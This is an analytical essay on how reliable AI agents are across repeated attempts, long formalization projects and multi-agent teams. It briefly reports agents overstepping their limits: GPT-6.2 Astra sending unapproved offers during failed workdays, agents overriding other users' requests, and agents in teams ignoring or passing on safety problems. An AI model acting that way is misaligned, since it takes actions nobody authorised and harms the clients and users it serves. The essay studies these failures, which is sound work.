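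These scores come from cases the researchers chose because three other models often got them wrong. On the easier cases, GPT-5.5 reached 92.6%. GPT-5.5 and the Qwen model are also older than the best models of December 2026.

Even a judge that rejects 90% of bad work can be misleading when nearly all the work is bad. Suppose GPT-5.5 judged freelance projects as accurately as it judged the harder recordings, and only 15 of 240 deliverables were acceptable. It would accept about 11 of those 15, along with about 23 of the 225 bad ones. The measured success rate would be 14% instead of 6%, and two-thirds of the approved deliverables would be unacceptable. The same judge would be much more useful for a job that agents usually get right.

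### Making five attempts and keeping the best

When an agent can't repair its faults, a client can ask it to start again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success (*p* = 0.3), the chance that at least one of five attempts (*k* = 5) succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 83%. The chance that all five succeed is only *p*^*k*, or about 0.2%.

The 83% helps only if someone can pick out the good result. A client can do this in seconds with five generated images, because they fit on one screen and she knows what she likes. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to judge one freelance deliverable in 2025, so five would take nearly an hour. They also had the professional's finished version for comparison, which a client wouldn't have. Most of the work they judged had obvious faults, but newer models' faults are harder to see.

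An hour of checking may still be worthwhile for a job that would take a professional 11.5 hours, the median for the index, but it is less so when success is rare. If Claude Fable 5 had the same 15.8% chance of success on every project, five attempts would include at least one acceptable deliverable about 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the client would spend the hour checking and find none.

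The client could leave the choice to an AI judge. Suppose the judge is as accurate as GPT-5.5 was on the harder recordings, each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the client takes the first deliverable the judge accepts. After up to five attempts, the client would get a good deliverable about 61% of the time, a bad one about 20% of the time and none about 19% of the time. That is about twice the success rate of a single attempt, but well below the 83% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

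Agents' own confidence is a weaker guide. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They then paired successes with failures and counted how often the success had the higher rating. In the results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents rated the success higher in 54% to 75% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. One of the lowest-scoring agents on this measure had the highest accuracy, 80%.

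The agents' confidence has become better calibrated: when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that is right on 80% of tasks would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 80% for every task, which wouldn't help a client find the failures. The pairs also came from different tasks, so they don't directly show how well an agent could choose between five attempts at the same task.

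### How often agents succeed every time

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that every task is equally difficult for the agent. Real results are very different, as this table shows by comparing them with the predicted success rate, *p*^*k*, calculated from each agent's average.

| Agent and test | Attempts per task | Average success | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time | Prediction for every time |
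|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated workdays | 3 | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 32% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | Less than 0.001% |

The agents succeeded on every attempt at a task far more often than the formula predicts, because some tasks were easy for them and others nearly impossible. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends estimating a separate success rate for each task before averaging. For the same reason, making five attempts at a hard project will usually help less than the formula predicts.

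Agents with similar average success rates can also differ greatly in how consistently they succeed. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and Kimi-K3 on 57.4%. But Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts, while Kimi-K3 completed only 17.6%. The second comparison matters much more to a company that needs the same refund procedure to work every day.

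Some failures recur however often the agent tries. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analyses with several stages. In one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they made every decision correctly in all three attempts. More attempts would probably not help much on these tasks, but a different model or a clearer instruction might.

Other failures are intermittent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It completed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. A benchmark that ran each task once could count any of the 24 as a success and would not show which ones the model could complete reliably.

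Measurements of consistency can vary between sets of runs. In that first set, the model's score varied on about a quarter of the tasks. When the researchers repeated 50 of the tasks with the same settings, it varied on 23, more than the 13 or so they would have expected. Three or five attempts are evidently too few to measure consistency precisely.

Rabanser and colleagues provide the broadest comparison over time. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two tests: GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and τ-bench, a customer service simulation. Accuracy rose a lot over that period. Reliability, a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

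The runs differed even though the team had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how busy a company's servers are, may lead a model to produce a different word. One different word early in a run can then lead to a different plan. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to do a task.

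The team describes consistency as low, which is a little harsh on the best agents. The highest score for consistent outcomes on Princeton's tracker is 0.87 out of 1. With five runs per task, that means the agent had the same result every time on roughly 80% to 86% of tasks, though on some of those it failed every time. The lowest score was 0.55. Older figures from the project make agents look less consistent than they were, because an earlier version of the formula, since corrected, gave zero to every task with mixed results.

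Repeating a job is safe only if the failed attempts do no harm. A client can delete four bad logos, but an agent working in a company's email and bank accounts can't make five attempts and keep the best. Barres and colleagues found 32 workdays that GPT-6.2 Astra completed on some attempts and failed on others. In half of them, the agent did something it was not allowed to do during a failed attempt. After one of its unapproved offers to the advertiser, the agent sent a second email to withdraw the slot, but the advertiser had already read the first.

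## What lets some projects of days or weeks succeed?

Unlike an agent that emails the wrong offer to an advertiser, an agent that writes a faulty proof can delete it and try again, using a proof-checking program to find the fault. In August 2026, dozens of agents worked this way for 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had expected to take years. Two months later, another group of agents finished an even larger proof in 24 days. These two projects are the strongest evidence that agents can do long work.

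### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that skip steps an expert would find obvious. The agents had to formalize a simplified version of that proof, which means rewriting it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They did not have to discover a new proof. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

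Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the run day by day. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, who directed the work, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. Claude agents wrote everything else, but they built on a lot of human work. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean proofs, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

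Their first attempts failed. Anthropic explains that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had built.

Prove2Me puts each statement the project needs on its own "card" and links the card to the smaller statements its proof relies on. An agent can prove a card or split it into smaller ones, and any agent can look up which cards are ready to work on. If statement C follows from A and B, one agent can prove C by assuming A and B exactly as written, while two others work on A and B. The platform counts C as fully proved only when all three proofs are done. Because the platform records the whole project, nobody has to remember it.

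Lean checked every attempted proof and reported where it failed. On the ninth day, for example, a file failed with several "Ambiguous term" errors. The agent worked out that two things in Mathlib were both called Gamma, and decided to use the full name of the one it meant. An agent making an animation rarely gets such precise feedback.

But Lean doesn't indicate when the statement an agent is trying to prove is false, so the agent would keep failing, perhaps for days. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. These reviewers sometimes made mistakes. On the last day, one approved a false statement, and another caught the error by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Such a mistake could waste time but could not put a false theorem into the proof, because Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove it.

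The agents wrote about six billion tokens to produce the finished proof, which had 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. That averages about 440 lines and 200,000 tokens per theorem. Most of the project's pieces were about the size of an ordinary programming task.

Without a checker, errors would almost certainly have ruined the project. An agent with a 99.99% chance of getting each theorem right would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 29,511 right. With a checker, an agent that succeeded on only 30% of its attempts would need an average of about 3.3 attempts per theorem, provided every theorem was within its ability. Low reliability on each theorem would therefore raise the project's cost without making it fail.

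The agents also needed a check of the whole proof. Prove2Me had compiled each theorem's proof separately, so the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. The build would have failed if any step was missing or relied on an assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An outside tool then confirmed that the final statement was Fermat's Last Theorem, and a second, independently written checker accepted the proof. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written Lean code needs some tests of this kind before anyone relies on it.

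### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a second run with a newer model. This time 1,000 agents formalized the theorem in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent assigned work to the other 999. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They wrote a third as many tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

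The second run shows that agents can organize a large project with ordinary tools, and that the first success was not just luck. It doesn't show that Prove2Me was unnecessary, because the second run had a better model, a larger team, and a good part of the planning already done. Anthropic gave the agents the definitions they needed, 47 smaller results from the first run, and a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones.

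Ordinary hardware limits can also interrupt a project. When Anthropic put about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the first run's output would cost about $240,000 and the second's about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read. The method also works on a smaller budget. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's Three Primes Theorem, a well-known result about sums of prime numbers, in three days.

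### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that formalized the classification theorem for finite simple groups in 24 days. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

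People did more here than in the Fermat project. Axiom gave the agents a blueprint that arranged statements from the original papers and books in the order needed for the proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors and credits eight of them with mathematical work.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
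|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| What people supplied | The goal and occasional priorities | 60 statements, definitions and 47 proved results | A blueprint and direction throughout |

The project had to deal with errors in the published proof as well as translate it. Most were trivial, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The most substantial involved a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the project had to use a different argument from the published one. The checker would not accept a proof that depended on a faulty step, so someone had to find and resolve the problem. In an ordinary long project, a wrong statement in the plan could spoil everything built on it.

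### What the checker did not test

The Fermat proof is correct, but it is bad code. About 40% of the theorem statements in its proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic result appears in more than 300 files. When Anthropic moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Mathlib would not accept the code as it stands. Most of these figures come from an assessment Claude itself made about two weeks after the run.

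The agents therefore did extremely well on the requirement that a program checked and poorly on the others, which is understandable, since nobody had asked for a tidy library. But a client who wanted code that other people could maintain would have rejected the library, just as clients reject a convincing picture of a bathroom when the 3D model behind it is malformed.

Agents may do better when reuse is part of the goal. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presented a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. It is a single library of about 16 million lines, and its definitions and theorems are ready for use in new proofs.

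### Methods that keep long work on track

Prove2Me's cards divide a goal into parts that agents can check separately. Software teams do the same with functions and tests. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, which is a demanding test that a computer can run without human judgment.

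Large migrations, which change the same thing throughout a program, are also easy to divide into parts. Stripe, a payments company, told Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 had completed one across 50 million lines of code in a day. Stripe estimated that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand.

Written plans help agents keep track of which parts depend on which, but the time estimates in them can be far off. In the Fermat project, one agent estimated that a step would take "weeks", and another agent finished it in two hours and 16 minutes. An agent also estimated "days" for a result whose proof depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. Another agent noticed the dependency, which helped the project more than an accurate schedule would have.

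Notes and saved files also make it safer to replace an agent's older context with a summary. In the Fermat project, the cards contained the exact statements, so an agent with a poor summary could lose its train of thought but not the definition it was working from. Similarly, a design agent could save a client's measurements in a file and read it before each new drawing.

Saved versions limit the damage from a bad change. Each of the 1,000 agents in the second Fermat run had its own branch in Git, a program that records every version of a set of files. The agents submitted finished proofs to a shared main version, where an automatic grader checked them. If an agent broke something on its own branch, the others could carry on. A designer's agent could also go back to the previous day's earbud design, but only after someone noticed that the new one was worse.

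Successful projects usually combine several methods, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. Comparing the failed Fermat attempts with the successful one gives only a partial answer, because Prove2Me changed the division of work, the shared record and the speed of checking at once.

### When a team does worse than one agent

Adding agents doesn't always improve the work. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use a team of agents where one would do better. Some spent months building elaborate systems before discovering what better prompts for a single agent could do.

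How the agents relate to each other seems to matter. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, taking a clear request and returning a clear result. A card on Prove2Me is a very clear request of this kind. Agents have more trouble working as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and nobody in charge.

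Two studies from November made controlled comparisons. One of them, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), simulated groups of people who had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests.

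The remedy depended on the setting. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. For the group orders, the researchers blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This fixed more failed orders than running them again without the block, so the second attempt alone does not explain the gain. The agents in these tests represented people with different wishes, so the results may not apply fully to a team with one client and one brief.

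*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, also common among people, in which each member of a group assumes that someone else will deal with a problem. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

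Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead and having a coordinator publish a safety specification did. The study was about safety rather than finished designs, but making one agent responsible for comparing the whole deliverable with the brief might similarly help a commissioned project. The formalization projects were less exposed to this problem because if every agent assumed that another would prove a statement, the statement's card would stay open and Fermat's Last Theorem would stay unproved.

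### Ordinary research and software work

Everyday work at AI companies has many of the same advantages, since it consists largely of code and measurements, but the results are much less impressive. OpenAI estimated that agents working without help in October 2026 succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

A 46% success rate is compatible with completing an 11-day proof. If an agent could prove each theorem on 46% of its attempts and a checker caught every failure, it would need only about 2.2 attempts per theorem on average. The same success rate is frustrating for a researcher who hands over a three-hour task and may have to read the result of each attempt to find out whether it is right.

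Being able to check the work can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's agents were far worse at writing the code that serves models to users than at monitoring training runs, even though a company can test serving code and measure its speed. The agents may lack the specialist knowledge to pass the tests, or realistic tests may be slow and expensive.

Software can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode 2.0 to judge whether a project's maintainers would merge an AI-written change. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. If that is roughly the share of changes that maintainers would accept, they would send back about half.

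Maintainers may reject working code because it duplicates an existing function, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to update. The Fermat code has all three faults. These standards may explain why the same model can help finish a proof that would take people years but fail to write a modest change that a maintainer will accept.

Companies announce the long runs that succeed and have little reason to report the ones that fail, so the famous projects are a selected group. They show that agents can finish a project of this size, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

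### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One reason to expect this is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts (Newsroom America). This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer. It is harder to use for a decision such as which research question to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

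METR's evaluations support part of the argument. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on METR's 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

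In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards. METR judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", basing this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

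These findings show fast progress on checkable work and continuing weakness in open-ended work. They don't show that the gap is growing, because that would require comparable measurements of both kinds of work over time. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information, but it notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's own open-ended tests are still new, and AI could have improved a lot at designing evaluations while still scoring zero, just as early scores on freelance projects failed to reflect improvement.

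Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues the opposite, that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check and is improving quickly there too. One of Todd's examples is LMCA, which compares models' scores for more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Another example is a test of realistic legal work, on which GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November, although the two results seem to come from different versions of the test.

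Todd's examples are good evidence against the claim that only mathematics and coding are improving. But each can be scored in some way, which makes it easier to check than much of what clients want, such as a bathroom that looks right to the person who uses it, for which nobody has a similar chart.

Both sides can also be right if they measure the gap differently. Suppose agents can handle checkable tasks of 64 minutes and open-ended tasks of one minute, and both lengths double every four months. A year later, the lengths are 512 minutes and eight minutes. The difference has grown from about one hour to more than eight, but open-ended work is still two years behind, as it was at the start. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 is consistent with a constant lag like this one, but also with a growing one.
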